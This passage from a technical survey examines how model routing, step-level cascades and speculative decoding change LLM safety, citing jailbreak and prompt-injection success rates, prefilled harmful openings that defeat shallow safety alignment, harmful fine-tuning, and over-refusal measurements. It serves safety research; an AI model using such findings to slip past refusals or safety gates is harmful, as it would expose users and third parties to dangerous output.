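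RouteLLM's developers trained the routers to choose between GPT-4 and Mixtral. Both groups of researchers then used the routers with other models without retraining them, so the estimated chance of a win still applied to the original pair, which was no longer in the system.

### Training a gate on harm

The obvious remedy is to train the gate to predict harm. *MultiTurnRoute* describes SafeRoute, which does something similar for safety classifiers. It runs a small classifier on most inputs and calls a large one only for the hard cases.

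Results for whole answers are less encouraging. *False Floors* trained routers to predict which model would produce harmful output, using 393 harmful requests and a pool of 44 models. It compared each router with the single model that did best on the training data and used the same kind of decomposition, multiplying the share of requests sent to other models by the difference in harm on those requests.

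When the test requests came from categories missing from the training data, routing between two models lowered the average rate of harmful output from 23.0 to 22.3 percent. Routing among all 44 models lowered it from 11.3 to 8.2 percent. In most of the tests, the router sent every request to the model that the fixed choice would have used. A router may also favour models that refuse too much. The model in the pool with the least harmful output refused harmless requests at 1.62 times the median rate.

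Prompt-based routing is also limited when the system acts as an agent, using tools to carry out a task, because a malicious instruction may arrive in a web page or an email after the router has chosen a model. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of such attacks, *False Floors* estimates that even a perfect router would reduce harm by at most two percentage points.

Conversations cause a similar problem, because most of the routers surveyed in *MultiTurnRoute* treat each query independently. OpenAI notes that a request can look harmless when seen without the warning signs from an earlier conversation. It therefore gives ChatGPT short notes about earlier safety-relevant context.

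### Routing in ChatGPT

OpenAI has published more than most providers about how it routes requests in a consumer product. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, ChatGPT used a fast model for most questions and a reasoning model for harder ones. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that chose between them based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and any explicit request to think hard. OpenAI kept training the router on signals including when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness. These are the same general targets as in the research systems.

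The system card also gives jailbreak results for each model separately. Converted to the percentage of unsafe answers, they are:

| Type of prompt | Fast model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 6.6 | 0.5 |
| Violence | 5.2 | 0.1 |
| Abuse, disinformation and hate | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| Sexual content | 3.3 | 0.5 |

Even if the router had sent all these prompts to the fast model, the excess would have been at most 6.1 points. That is far below the gaps for Mistral or Mixtral, though the fast model gave unsafe answers to crime prompts about 13 times as often as the reasoning model.

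In September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI said it chose reasoning models because they follow safety guidelines more consistently and better resist adversarial prompts. Later that month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that the system switched models temporarily and for individual messages, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked (quoted in Willison, 2025).

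In October 2025, OpenAI wrote that it would now use GPT-5 Instant to answer sensitive messages sent to a non-reasoning model or under the automatic setting, so that people in distress got a helpful reply sooner. That month it reported, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), that it had retrained the default model with help from more than 170 mental health experts, and that responses falling short of its standards had dropped by 65 to 80 percent. In terms of the formula, OpenAI had narrowed the gap between the models, so it mattered less if the router missed a sensitive message.

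OpenAI has since withdrawn most of its routing by difficulty. According to the *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), automatic switching to a reasoning model ended for Free and Go users in December 2025 and for Plus and Pro subscribers on 14 September 2026. The September note adds that ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety purposes." An October version of the help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* repeated this for Plus and Pro. The December version omits the sentence but does not announce an end to safety switching.

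The fast and reasoning modes have also grown closer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026) reports that since August 2026 one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, has handled both quick and longer replies for paying subscribers. OpenAI said the change was meant to make tone and behaviour more consistent. Both modes now use the same weights, but the model may still refuse more reliably when it reasons for longer than when it answers at once.

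Some changes of model have little to do with the difficulty of a request. When users reach a limit on reasoning, ChatGPT may continue with another available model. For certain cybersecurity and biology requests, OpenAI runs additional safety checks on its stronger models and may offer to retry the request on GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model without those checks. The user has to choose this option, and OpenAI's other safeguards still apply. The retry moves a sensitive request to a weaker model, which is the opposite of what the 2025 rule for distress does. That could be reasonable if the main danger is expert help with an attack, because a weaker model can provide less of it, but OpenAI does not give this as its reason.

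## Accepting whole reasoning steps by a quality score

A router chooses a model once per query, while a step-level cascade chooses again at every step of a reasoning model's output, which can mean dozens of choices for one reply. The small model writes a step, usually ending at a blank line, and a scorer rates it. If the rating reaches a threshold, the step stays and the small model writes the next one. If not, the software deletes the step and the large model writes a replacement.

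Exact verification guarantees that the output follows the large model's distribution, but in long reasoning it rejects many drafts only because their wording differs from the large model's. Step-level systems give up this guarantee to keep any step whose content is acceptable, regardless of its wording.

### The large model as scorer

In *SpecReason* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), the large model scores each drafted step. The software adds a short prompt after the step, and the large model answers with a single digit from 0 to 9. With a threshold of 7, the software keeps any step that scores 7 or more. Because the large model has already processed the earlier text, it reads only about 70 new tokens per check, which takes about as long as generating one or two tokens.

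Pan and colleagues designed the method for the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They argue that a step is useful for its idea, not its exact words, and that reasoning models often notice and correct earlier mistakes. They tested large models with 32 billion parameters, paired with small ones with 1.5 billion, on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. The small model wrote roughly 37 to 80 percent of the steps, and the system ran 1.4 to 3.0 times as fast as the large model alone.

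Accuracy also rose, by 0.4 to 9.0 percentage points. Much of this gain occurs because the small models write more briefly, so the system more often reaches an answer within the limit of 8,192 tokens per reply.

The threshold has a large effect. For one pair of models, Pan and colleagues report these results on samples of each problem set:

| Problems | Accuracy at threshold 3 (%) | Accuracy at threshold 7 (%) | Time at threshold 3 (s) | Time at threshold 7 (s) |
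|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 59.4 | 63.7 | 35.7 | 69.2 |
| AIME | 22.3 | 39.3 | 109.4 | 261.9 |
| GPQA (science) | 33.1 | 50.7 | 72.7 | 223.0 |

A loose threshold did the most damage on AIME and GPQA, where the small model was much weaker than the large one. By analogy, it should damage refusals most when the small model's safety training is much weaker than the large model's. A strict threshold helps only if harmful steps get low scores.

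A second setting makes the large model write the first n steps. Raising n from 0 to 40 on AIME increased accuracy from 33.2 to 37.3 percent and time from 270 to 293 seconds. This setting might matter more for refusals than for mathematics, because a reasoning model can settle on refusing or complying in its early steps, but Pan and colleagues tested only mathematics and science.

### A reward model as scorer

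*Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes RSD, a system that uses a third model to score drafts. This process reward model is trained to rate each step of a solution, and it gives every drafted step y a score r(y) between 0 and 1. RSD keeps the step if the score reaches a threshold t and otherwise calls the large model. A threshold of 0.7 worked well in most tests.

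If q and p now stand for the two models' distributions over whole steps, the system samples from

π(y) = ω(r(y)) · q(y) + ν · p(y)

where ω(r) is the probability of keeping a step with score r, and ν = 1 − Σ ω(r(y)) · q(y) is the probability that a draft fails. With a fixed threshold, ω is 1 for scores of at least t and 0 for lower ones. The first term covers steps that the small model drafts and the gate keeps. The second covers steps that the large model writes after a failed draft.

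The token-specific cascade has a formula of the same form, but it keeps a drafted token only if p gives that token enough probability. RSD's gate doesn't use p at all. Suppose the first step in the running example either refuses or complies. The system's probability of complying then depends on which of the two steps the reward model rates highly:

| Steps that reach the threshold | Running example (q = 0.70) | Small model fine-tuned to comply (q = 0.95) |
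|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Only "comply" | 0.73 | 0.955 |
| Only "refuse" | 0.07 | 0.095 |
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The paper proves that RSD's expected score is at least as high as the small model's if the large model scores at least as well on average and ω never falls as r rises. This is because rejected drafts have below-average scores, and the large model replaces them with steps that are at least average. The paper also proves that, for a given share of calls to the large model, a sharp threshold gives the highest expected score. Both results concern only r, so they imply nothing about refusals if r does not measure harm.

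RSD averaged 72.7 percent on six reasoning benchmarks when the large model had 72 billion parameters and the small model and scorer had 7 billion each. The large model alone averaged 71.8 percent, and ordinary speculative decoding averaged 71.1 percent. On MATH, RSD scored 88.0 percent against the large model's 85.6 percent, with up to 4.4 times less computation. At the fixed threshold of 0.7, RSD beat the large model's average in seven of eight configurations. In the eighth, accuracy on GPQA fell from 28.8 to 20.2 percent.

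With a smaller pair of models, the small one solved 48 percent of the MATH questions on its own, and the large model never processed those questions. In SpecReason, the large model at least reads every step, so its safety training might affect the score.

Results were worse on general chat. RSD's developers knew of no process reward model for open-ended text, so they used one trained to rate complete replies and did little tuning of the threshold. On AlpacaEval, which compares replies with those of a reference model, RSD won 18.85 percent of comparisons, the large model 24.47 percent and the small model 7.09 percent. RSD therefore lost about a third of the large model's lead over the small one in the kind of traffic where most refusals occur.

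### Predicting the large model's advantage

A low score does not mean that the large model would do better. Maheswaran, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Arbitrage*, found that when RSD sent 70 percent of steps to the large model, about 40 percent of all steps came back with no improvement in score. They base the decision on the difference

Δ = s_p − s_q

where s_p is the reward model's score for the step the large model would write, and s_q is its score for the draft. An ideal gate would call the large model whenever Δ exceeded a threshold. Because computing s_p requires running the large model, Maheswaran and colleagues trained a router to predict from the earlier text and the draft whether Δ would be positive.

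The router was trained on steps from 30,000 mathematics questions. Its predictions had a rank correlation of only about 0.15 with the true advantage, but it correctly classified about 70 percent of the steps worth keeping and 73 percent of those worth rewriting. At matched accuracy, the system was up to 1.62 times as fast as RSD on MATH and up to 1.97 times as fast on a set of olympiad problems.

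A safety gate should, in principle, compare the two models, but comparing them on mathematical quality can favour compliance over refusal. Suppose the reward model gives a compliant step 0.6 and a refusal 0.3. RSD would reject the compliant draft at a threshold of 0.7, and the large model would then refuse 90 percent of the time. An ideal version of Arbitrage would keep the draft whenever the large model was going to refuse, because the refusal would score lower.

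### Why a harmful step can score well

In *SafeSpec*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed SpecReason's method and used a scoring prompt that tells the large model to judge a step "solely based on factual correctness and logical validity". An accurate instruction for causing harm meets both criteria if it follows logically from the previous step.

Such steps are common once a model has begun to comply. *HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,018 chains of reasoning in which four open models went along with harmful requests. One of the four was QwQ-32B, a large model in the SpecReason tests. Human annotators labelled 691 sentences, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then labelled the full set of 56,931. The 16 labels include breaking a harmful task into parts, supplying harmful technical detail, overcoming a practical obstacle and checking that harmful instructions are accurate.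 All four kinds of sentence would tend to get high scores for correctness, and the accuracy checks also make the harmful answer more correct.

About 69 percent of the sentences were harmful and 8.5 percent resisted the request. Kakkar and colleagues selected only chains that an earlier project had labelled harmful or partly harmful, so these shares don't measure how often models comply. But they show that harmful reasoning contains many steps that look innocent or even cautious. "This activity is illegal" could be a warning that leads to a refusal or an empty disclaimer before instructions, and a step-level gate has to score the sentence before the next step exists.

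Process reward models are also unreliable judges of correctness. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) found that rewording a worked solution barely changed its score, as it should, but many solutions also kept high scores after the researchers inserted false assumptions. They conclude that these models work as "fluency detectors rather than reasoning verifiers". One of the two model families they tested, Skywork, supplied the scorers for both RSD and Arbitrage. A fluent harmful step may therefore pass even if its content is wrong.

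Newer gates use different scores but still don't measure harm. *From Tokens to Steps* (2026) also found that reward models often rate incorrect drafts highly. It replaces them with two signals from inside the language model: its confidence, and whether a step is grounded in the preceding text. However, a harmful step can be well grounded in a harmful request. The gate in *ConfSpec* (2026) uses the small model's confidence, so it has the same weaknesses as other confidence gates.

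*ConfSpec* also tests an earlier method, LookaheadReasoning, in which a separate judge checks whether steps from the two models mean the same thing. A refusal and a compliant step differ in meaning, so this check should detect the disagreement that a quality score misses.

### Attack success with SpecReason

Xu and colleagues tested whether a step-level cascade weakens refusals. They used two systems, one pairing Qwen3-32B with the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 and the other pairing a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with an 8-billion-parameter one. The test prompts covered seven types of jailbreak. Six disguised the same 100 harmful requests in different ways, and the seventh was a fixed set of 50 prompts.

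The paper's text equates its "No Defense" baseline with SpecReason, but its tables list the two separately. The tables also give "No Defense" a speed of exactly 1.00 and the same attack success rates whichever small model supplies the drafts, so it is almost certainly the large model running alone. The table below treats it that way.

| Type of attack | Qwen alone | Qwen, speculative decoding | Qwen, SpecReason | 70B alone | 70B, speculative decoding | 70B, SpecReason |
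|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting the model's attention | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Code or encryption | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Nested stories | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Request posed as analysis | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Rewritten scenarios | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Traps in the reasoning | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
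| Planted reasoning (50 prompts) | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| **Average attack success** | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| **Over-refusal** | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

Speculative decoding left the averages almost unchanged, as expected from the theorem on exact verification. SpecReason raised them by about 2 points on Qwen and 7 on the 70-billion-parameter model. Its effect on individual attacks ranged from a fall of 7 points to a rise of 28.

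XSTest measures over-refusal with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. On Qwen, SpecReason answered slightly more attacks and refused slightly more harmless requests. On the 70-billion-parameter model, it refused no harmless requests. The paper gives that model's own over-refusal rate as 0.03 in one table and 0.05 in two others, so changes of a few percentage points mean little.

### How much of the difference could be noise

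Xu and colleagues give no error bars and do not name the judge that decided whether an attack succeeded. If each prompt counts as an independent trial, the 95 percent margin of error on the difference between two averages is about 5 points. This estimate is rough because six of the attacks reuse the same 100 requests and every system answered the same prompts.

The rise on Qwen is well within the margin. The rise on the 70-billion-parameter model is slightly outside it, but more than half of that rise comes from the attack with 50 prompts, where successes went from 23 to 37. Without that attack, the average rises by only 3 points. Exact verification can reproduce nearly the same text, and therefore the same chance outcomes, so the close match between speculative decoding and the large model doesn't show that the noise is small.

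A third pairing, in which a 4-billion-parameter Qwen wrote the drafts for Qwen3-32B, gave the opposite result. SpecReason's average attack success was 0.59, compared with 0.65 for the large model alone, and it was lower for all seven attacks. This fall is also slightly larger than the margin. A better small model could explain it, but Xu and colleagues do not report attack success for any small model alone, so there is no way to check the excess-error formula.

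The largest rise came with a safety reminder in the system prompt. The reminder cut the attack success rate against the 70-billion-parameter model to 0.23, but SpecReason's rate with the same reminder was 0.35, and it was higher on six of the seven attacks. Sampling noise alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Perhaps the small model followed the reminder less reliably. There was no such gap with the other prompt-based defence, an optimised suffix, where the rates were 0.39 for the large model and 0.38 for SpecReason. With Qwen and its 1.7-billion-parameter draft model, the reminder gave rates of 0.31 for the large model alone and 0.34 for SpecReason.

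These results show that a step-level cascade can be more or less safe than its large model, depending on the pair of models, but they don't establish a typical size for the effect. All the attacks were jailbreaks, and most succeeded against the large models alone about half the time or more. Large models refuse plain harmful requests far more reliably, so a weak small model has more room to raise the success rate on those.

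### A stricter quality threshold

Xu and colleagues set the quality threshold to 9 by default, the highest possible value. If they also used 9 for SpecReason, as the paper implies, the results in the table are for the strictest version of that gate. A threshold of 7 would accept more of the small model's steps.

SafeSpec's developers varied the quality-score threshold only in their own system, which adds a separate safety check. Raising the threshold lowered attack success on Qwen3-32B, which they attribute to removing low-quality drafts that are more vulnerable to jailbreaks. They plot this trend but don't state the rates. Because the safety check was also running, the result doesn't show how much protection a strict quality threshold gives alone.

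Raising the threshold from 6 to 9 also increased accuracy from 0.90 to 0.96 on school mathematics, from 0.64 to 0.78 on MATH and from 0.43 to 0.52 on GPQA. Strict thresholds slow the system down according to the paper's main text, but cause no loss of efficiency according to its appendix. The main text's claim is more plausible, because the large model has to rewrite every step that fails.

### Adding a safety score

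SafeSpec keeps the quality score and adds a second score for safety. It handles each segment of text as follows:

1. The small model drafts the segment.
2. The large model reads the earlier text, the draft and the scoring prompt in one pass. The most probable digit after the prompt is the quality score. The safety score comes from the large model's hidden state at the last token of the draft, meaning the internal numbers from which it would predict the next token. A small added network, the safety head, converts them into a score between 0 and 1.
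3. If the safety score is below 0.4, the software deletes the draft, whatever its quality. This is the rollback.
4. The software then inserts a reflection prompt, a sentence telling the model to check whether the text is harmful and to refuse if it is. The small model samples 20 new segments, and the software keeps the one with the highest safety score. A retry limit prevents endless loops.
5. If the draft is safe but its quality score is below 9, the large model rewrites it. Otherwise the draft stays.

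The safety score takes almost no extra computation because the large model already processes the draft to produce the quality score. As the paper describes the procedure, the safety head does not check a segment rewritten in step 5, but it does receive that segment as context for the next one.

To train the head, Xu and colleagues collected replies from both models to 511 plain harmful requests, 520 jailbreaks and 50 harmless prompts. They cut the replies into steps, and a separate safety classifier labelled the text up to the end of each step. The researchers did not change the large model's weights. All the training jailbreaks used nested stories, which are also one of the seven jailbreak types in the test. Leaving that type out raises the full system's average attack success only from 0.07 to about 0.08.

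The next table compares the full system with versions that each lack one part, and with a simpler setup in which a 0.6-billion-parameter guard model reads the finished reply and replaces it with a refusal if it looks unsafe.

| Version | Qwen: attack success | Qwen: over-refusal | 70B: attack success | 70B: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SafeSpec | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| One new sample instead of 20 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
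| No reflection prompt | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| Refusal at the first alarm | 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Separate guard model | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.25 |

The reflection prompt contributed most. Without it, the small model kept continuing the harmful text, and choosing the safest of 20 continuations helped much less. The guard model stopped more attacks than SafeSpec but refused about twice as many harmless requests. Xu and colleagues chose a very small guard to save memory, so a larger one might narrow that gap.

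Refusing at the first alarm stopped nearly all attacks, but it also refused 73 percent of the harmless XSTest prompts on Qwen and 64 percent on the 70-billion model. Xu and colleagues attribute these refusals to a high rate of false alarms. Even a low rate per step would add up over a long reply. A head that wrongly flagged 2.6 percent of steps would stop 73 percent of harmless 50-step replies.

However, the paper's alarm count does not fit this result. The paper reports an average of 0.32 alarms per XSTest prompt for the same Qwen pair, which means at most 32 percent of the prompts raised one. That is too few to produce a refusal rate of 73 percent, so the two experiments may have used different settings.

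### What the repair depends on

The small model writes all 20 new samples, so the repair works only if that model can still produce a safe continuation. If each sample is safe with probability s, independently of the others, the chance of at least one safe sample is

1 − (1 − s)²⁰

In the running example, the small model refuses with probability s = 0.30, so the chance is 99.9 percent. For the version fine-tuned to comply 95 percent of the time, s is 0.05 and the chance falls to 64 percent. If s were 0.01, it would be 18 percent. The reflection prompt should raise s, but it might have no effect on a fine-tuned model, and Xu and colleagues tested only small models with their ordinary training. Having the large model write the new samples would remove this dependence on the small model, but it would take more compute.

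On ordinary mathematics and science questions, SafeSpec ran 2.06 times as fast as Qwen3-32B alone, compared with 2.14 times for SpecReason. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the speedups were 1.76 and 1.81 times. With Qwen, SafeSpec lowered accuracy on GPQA from 0.58 to 0.52, but SpecReason also lowered it to 0.53, so most of the loss came from the cascade rather than the safety check.

Under attack, the Qwen system raised 3.81 alarms per prompt and ran at 0.87 times the speed of the large model alone. Xu and colleagues regard this as acceptable because attacks are a small share of normal traffic. An attacker who sent many such prompts could make the system slower than the large model alone.

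## Which safety-relevant outputs are most at risk

Refusals are more at risk than most outputs because a changed token at the start of a reply can turn a refusal into an answer. A change near the end may alter only a single word.

### Shallow safety alignment

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call safety training shallow when it mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. On HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, the safety-trained Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1 percent of the time. The base version, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers 68.6 percent of the time. Forcing its replies to begin with "I cannot" reduced that rate to 16.4 percent, and "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced it to 2.1 percent.

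The researchers also gave both versions the same harmful answers and compared their next-token distributions at each position. The distributions differed far more in the first few tokens than later. In the extreme case, training could give a harmful answer's first token zero probability and still leave the rest of the answer certain to follow if that token appeared.

Qi and colleagues trace this to how developers train models. People who write example replies don't normally write a refusal that begins halfway through a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own replies, and once these open with refusals, it rarely produces a harmful continuation to learn from. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* adds that next-token prediction tends to continue a reply in the direction it has already taken.

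### What a bad opening does

A large model running alone rarely produces a harmful opening, so its behaviour after one seldom matters. In a cascade, the small model can supply that opening. Qi and colleagues measured the effect of such openings by starting a model's reply with the first few tokens of a harmful answer and letting the model continue. Without these tokens, Llama-2-7B-Chat almost never gave a harmful answer.

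| Harmful tokens already in the reply | Harmful answers (%) | Harmful answers after recovery training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 51.5 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 56.1 | 3.4 |
| 40 | 57.0 | 4.5 |

Five tokens raised the rate of harmful answers about three-quarters as much as forty did. But Llama-2 still avoided a harmful answer more than half the time after five tokens, so the first-token probabilities in the running example overstate the final harm. At Llama-2's rate of recovery, a system that opens with "comply" 70 percent of the time would give a harmful answer about 29 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the large model alone. This assumes that the large model writes everything after the opening. Recovery is probably less likely if the system keeps accepting the small model's drafts.

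The right-hand column shows the effect of further training on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and becomes a refusal. The model's scores on most other benchmarks barely changed.

Shallow training also makes a small model easy to alter. Fine-tuning Llama-2 on 100 harmful examples raised its attack success rate from 1.5 to 87.9 percent in six training steps. The model's probabilities changed most in the first few tokens, where a cascade is most sensitive. When Qi and colleagues strongly penalised changes to the first five tokens during this kind of fine-tuning, the final attack success rate was 4.6 percent.

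### How far newer models recover

Shallow alignment persists in models newer than Llama-2, which dates from 2023. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with much longer openings, which they took from a GPT model they had deliberately trained to be harmful. After 25 harmful tokens, refusal rates on AdvBench fell from nearly 100 percent to below 10 percent, even for OpenAI's gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly but was below 25 percent after 100 tokens. The researchers checked only the next 50 tokens for refusal phrases, so they would have missed refusals that came later or were less direct.

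Recovery training also became less effective as the number of harmful tokens grew. After 500 harmful tokens, a version of Gemma 2 with this training refused 47 to 61 percent of the time, depending on the dataset, while the ordinary version refused at most 1.3 percent of the time.

The large model may still recognise the harm. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues inserted the marker that normally opens the model's turn into the middle of a harmful reply, and Claude Sonnet 4 then refused more than 95 percent of the time, even 500 tokens into the reply. A cascade could insert the same marker whenever the large model takes over mid-reply, though nobody in these studies tested this.

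Several newer training methods aim at deeper safety. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), which, as its title suggests, trains a model in stages, reports suppressing unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method between positions 20 and 100. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) trained models on deliberately bad openings. For an 8-billion-parameter model, this raised a score for safety awareness in the reasoning from 62.9 to 75.1 when the reply began badly, but lowered the safety scores under ordinary prompting.

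Resistance to forced openings can also get worse between releases. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports a minor regression from Sonnet 4.6, although most other alignment measures improved.

*Self-ReSET* (2026) notes that fixed recovery examples differ substantially from the reasoning a model produces by itself. This mismatch could be larger in a cascade because the unsafe text comes from another model.

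Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, studied how models respond to text that someone else inserted into their replies. They tested harmless preferences, such as independent games over blockbusters, so that ordinary refusals would not affect the result. When the inserted reasoning supported the option Claude Opus 4.5 normally rejected, the model returned to its usual choice 48.6 percent of the time. A mismatch in style mainly affected whether models identified the text as foreign, while a mismatch in preference mainly affected whether they abandoned it. Small and large models from the same family often write alike, so the large model may be less likely to identify the small one's text as foreign.

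### Early and late drift in a cascade

Zhang and colleagues, who tested six relaxed verification methods, derived a bound that combines the amount of drift with its position:

|change in average score| ≤ Σ TVₜ · Iₜ

Here TVₜ is the largest drift at position t. The sensitivity Iₜ is the largest change in the average score that the choice of token at that position can cause if the large model writes the rest. The score can be any measure between 0 and 1, including the share of harmful answers.

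In the running example, the lenient ratio test with α = 0.5 causes a drift of 0.10 at the first token. If a "comply" opening leads to a harmful answer 42 percent of the time and a refusal never does, the sensitivity is 0.42, and this drift can raise the chance of a harmful answer by at most 4.2 percentage points. At a later position where the choice of token changes that chance by only one percentage point, the same drift can raise it by at most 0.1 points.

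Zhang and colleagues estimated sensitivity by taking the most likely tokens at a position, having the large model finish the reply several times from each, and comparing the scores. Sensitivity was concentrated in the first few tokens in the jailbreak and prompt-injection tests but spread more evenly in mathematics and programming. Drift was also largest at the start of replies, so the two factors compounded each other.

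The next table converts their results to percentages. The relaxed figures are averages over six methods and many settings, some of them very loose.

| Models and test | Small model alone | Large model alone | Exact verification | Relaxed verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B/8B: jailbreaks resisted | 19.5 | 89.5 | 90.8 | 74.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B/8B: prompt injections resisted | 3.0 | 82.0 | 75.3 | 58.3 |
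| Qwen3 0.6B/8B: programming | 39.6 | 85.4 | 83.0 | 79.6 |
| Qwen3 0.6B/8B: school mathematics | 50.0 | 93.0 | 93.0 | 90.1 |
| Llama 1B/8B: jailbreaks resisted | 10.5 | 91.5 | 84.1 | 65.7 |
| Llama 1B/8B: prompt injections resisted | 6.0 | 83.0 | 81.7 | 64.1 |
| Llama 1B/8B: programming | 42.7 | 70.1 | 68.3 | 65.0 |
| Llama 1B/8B: school mathematics | 41.0 | 82.0 | 81.0 | 78.5 |

Relaxed verification lowered resistance to attacks by 15 to 26 points but accuracy by only 3 to 6 points. Resistance often began to fall when the system accepted about 30 percent of drafted tokens, whereas accuracy held until about 70 percent for several methods.

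The exact-verification column gives a rough idea of the noise in the results. These tests used temperature zero, so that column should match the large model almost perfectly, but Llama's resistance to jailbreaks was seven points lower. Rounding, the automated judge or a fault in the code could explain the difference. The accuracy losses are within seven points, but the resistance losses are much larger.

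Zhang and colleagues then applied the exact test to the first few tokens of each reply and the relaxed test to the rest. Applying the exact test to only the first token raised resistance to jailbreaks by about 19 points with Qwen but only 3 with Llama. Applying it to the first four raised resistance by 26 points with Llama, with almost no loss of speed. The first token may matter less with Llama because Llama models nearly always open refusals with "I", which can also begin a compliant answer.

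Early checks gave less complete protection against prompt injections. Checking eight tokens restored all the resistance the Qwen system had lost relative to exact verification, but only about 60 percent of what the Llama system had lost.

Drift late in a reply can still cause harm. *Inference-Time Vulnerability Beyond Shallow Safety* reports that inserting a few tokens at any point in a reply can substantially change how safely the model continues. A reply may also start with harmless background and become dangerous only when it gives a quantity or a procedure.

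### Rare harms

Small amounts of drift matter most for harms that the large model almost never produces. Suppose it gives a harmful reply once in 1,000 replies, and the total variation distance between the system's complete replies and the large model's is 0.02. Since no event's probability can differ by more than that distance, the system's rate of harm could reach

0.001 + 0.02 = 0.021

which is 21 times the original rate. Any quality score between 0 and 1 obeys the same limit, so average accuracy of 80 percent could fall to 78 percent at worst and might not move at all.

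A gate that keeps the small model's reply for 2 percent of queries would have an average distance of at most 0.02. The rate of harmful replies would reach its upper limit of 0.021 only if every kept reply were harmful and the large model would have answered all those queries safely. If 1 percent of the kept replies were harmful and the gate chose queries at random, the overall rate would rise from 0.001 to about 0.0012. A gate that selects harmful requests for the small model would come much closer to the limit, and Kassem and colleagues found routers that sent most such requests to the weaker model.

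With relaxed verification, the distance between complete replies is usually far above 0.02 because every change of wording counts towards it, so the ceiling is too high to be useful. For a single token, the lenient ratio test has a tighter limit, proportional to the large model's probability for that token.

Ordinary tests are too small to find these changes. A tester would need about 23,500 replies from each system to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 1 to 2 in 1,000 replies. Kadadekar's experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least seven or eight percentage points.

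### Gaps within newer model families

The 70- to 81-point gaps in resistance to jailbreaks come from very small open models. Anthropic (2026) reports much smaller gaps on its *Transparency Hub*, where it compares its small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, with three more capable ones:

| Harmful requests refused (%) | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 84.3 | 85.2 | 81.0 | 88.5 |
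| Computer use | 82.6 | 79.5 | 79.5 | 87.5 |

The previous small model, Haiku 4.5, refused only 66.6 and 58.9 percent, so a difference in size does not have to produce a large gap. Anthropic tested each model separately, not in a cascade. Even with similar averages, Haiku and Sonnet could in principle have disagreed on as many as 30 percent of the coding requests.

### Over-refusal and false statements

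Over-refusal depends on the opening words of a response as much as justified refusal does. If a system accepts "I cannot" from an overcautious small model, the large model will probably complete the refusal. Qi and colleagues' finding that base models tended to continue a refusal they were forced to start supports this, although they tested only harmful requests.

Evidence that small and large models differ in over-refusal is limited. Haiku 5.5 refused 0.33 percent of legitimate election requests and helped with 98.9 percent of permitted security tasks, which leaves little room for a larger model to do better. According to Anthropic's system card, Claude Opus 5's over-refusal rates are among the lowest of any recent model. These results are for models tested individually. In the step-level cascades that Xu and colleagues tested, over-refusal rose with one pair of models and fell with another.

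A false statement can appear anywhere in a reply, so checking the first few tokens exactly would give little protection. The large model may also build on a wrong date or dose already in the text. Anthropic asked its models factual questions on 41 subjects and scored right answers against wrong ones. Sonnet 5.5 scored below every other Claude model tested except the older Sonnet 5. But under pressure to say something false, its statements matched its beliefs more often than Opus 5.5's did. These comparisons also cover each model on its own. Confidence gates are better suited to factual errors than to harmful compliance, but they miss errors the small model makes confidently.

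### Bias and low-resource languages

Bias is the class with the least evidence. Kadadekar found no detectable change on 198 bias questions under exact verification, as the theorem predicts. Anthropic's scores for political even-handedness rose from 86.2 percent for Sonnet 5 to 97.9 percent for Sonnet 5.5, so two versions of one product can differ considerably, but these scores do not compare models of different sizes. Relaxed verification could plausibly change bias where the large model assigns substantial probability to both a fair and a biased answer, because many relaxed rules then accept either.

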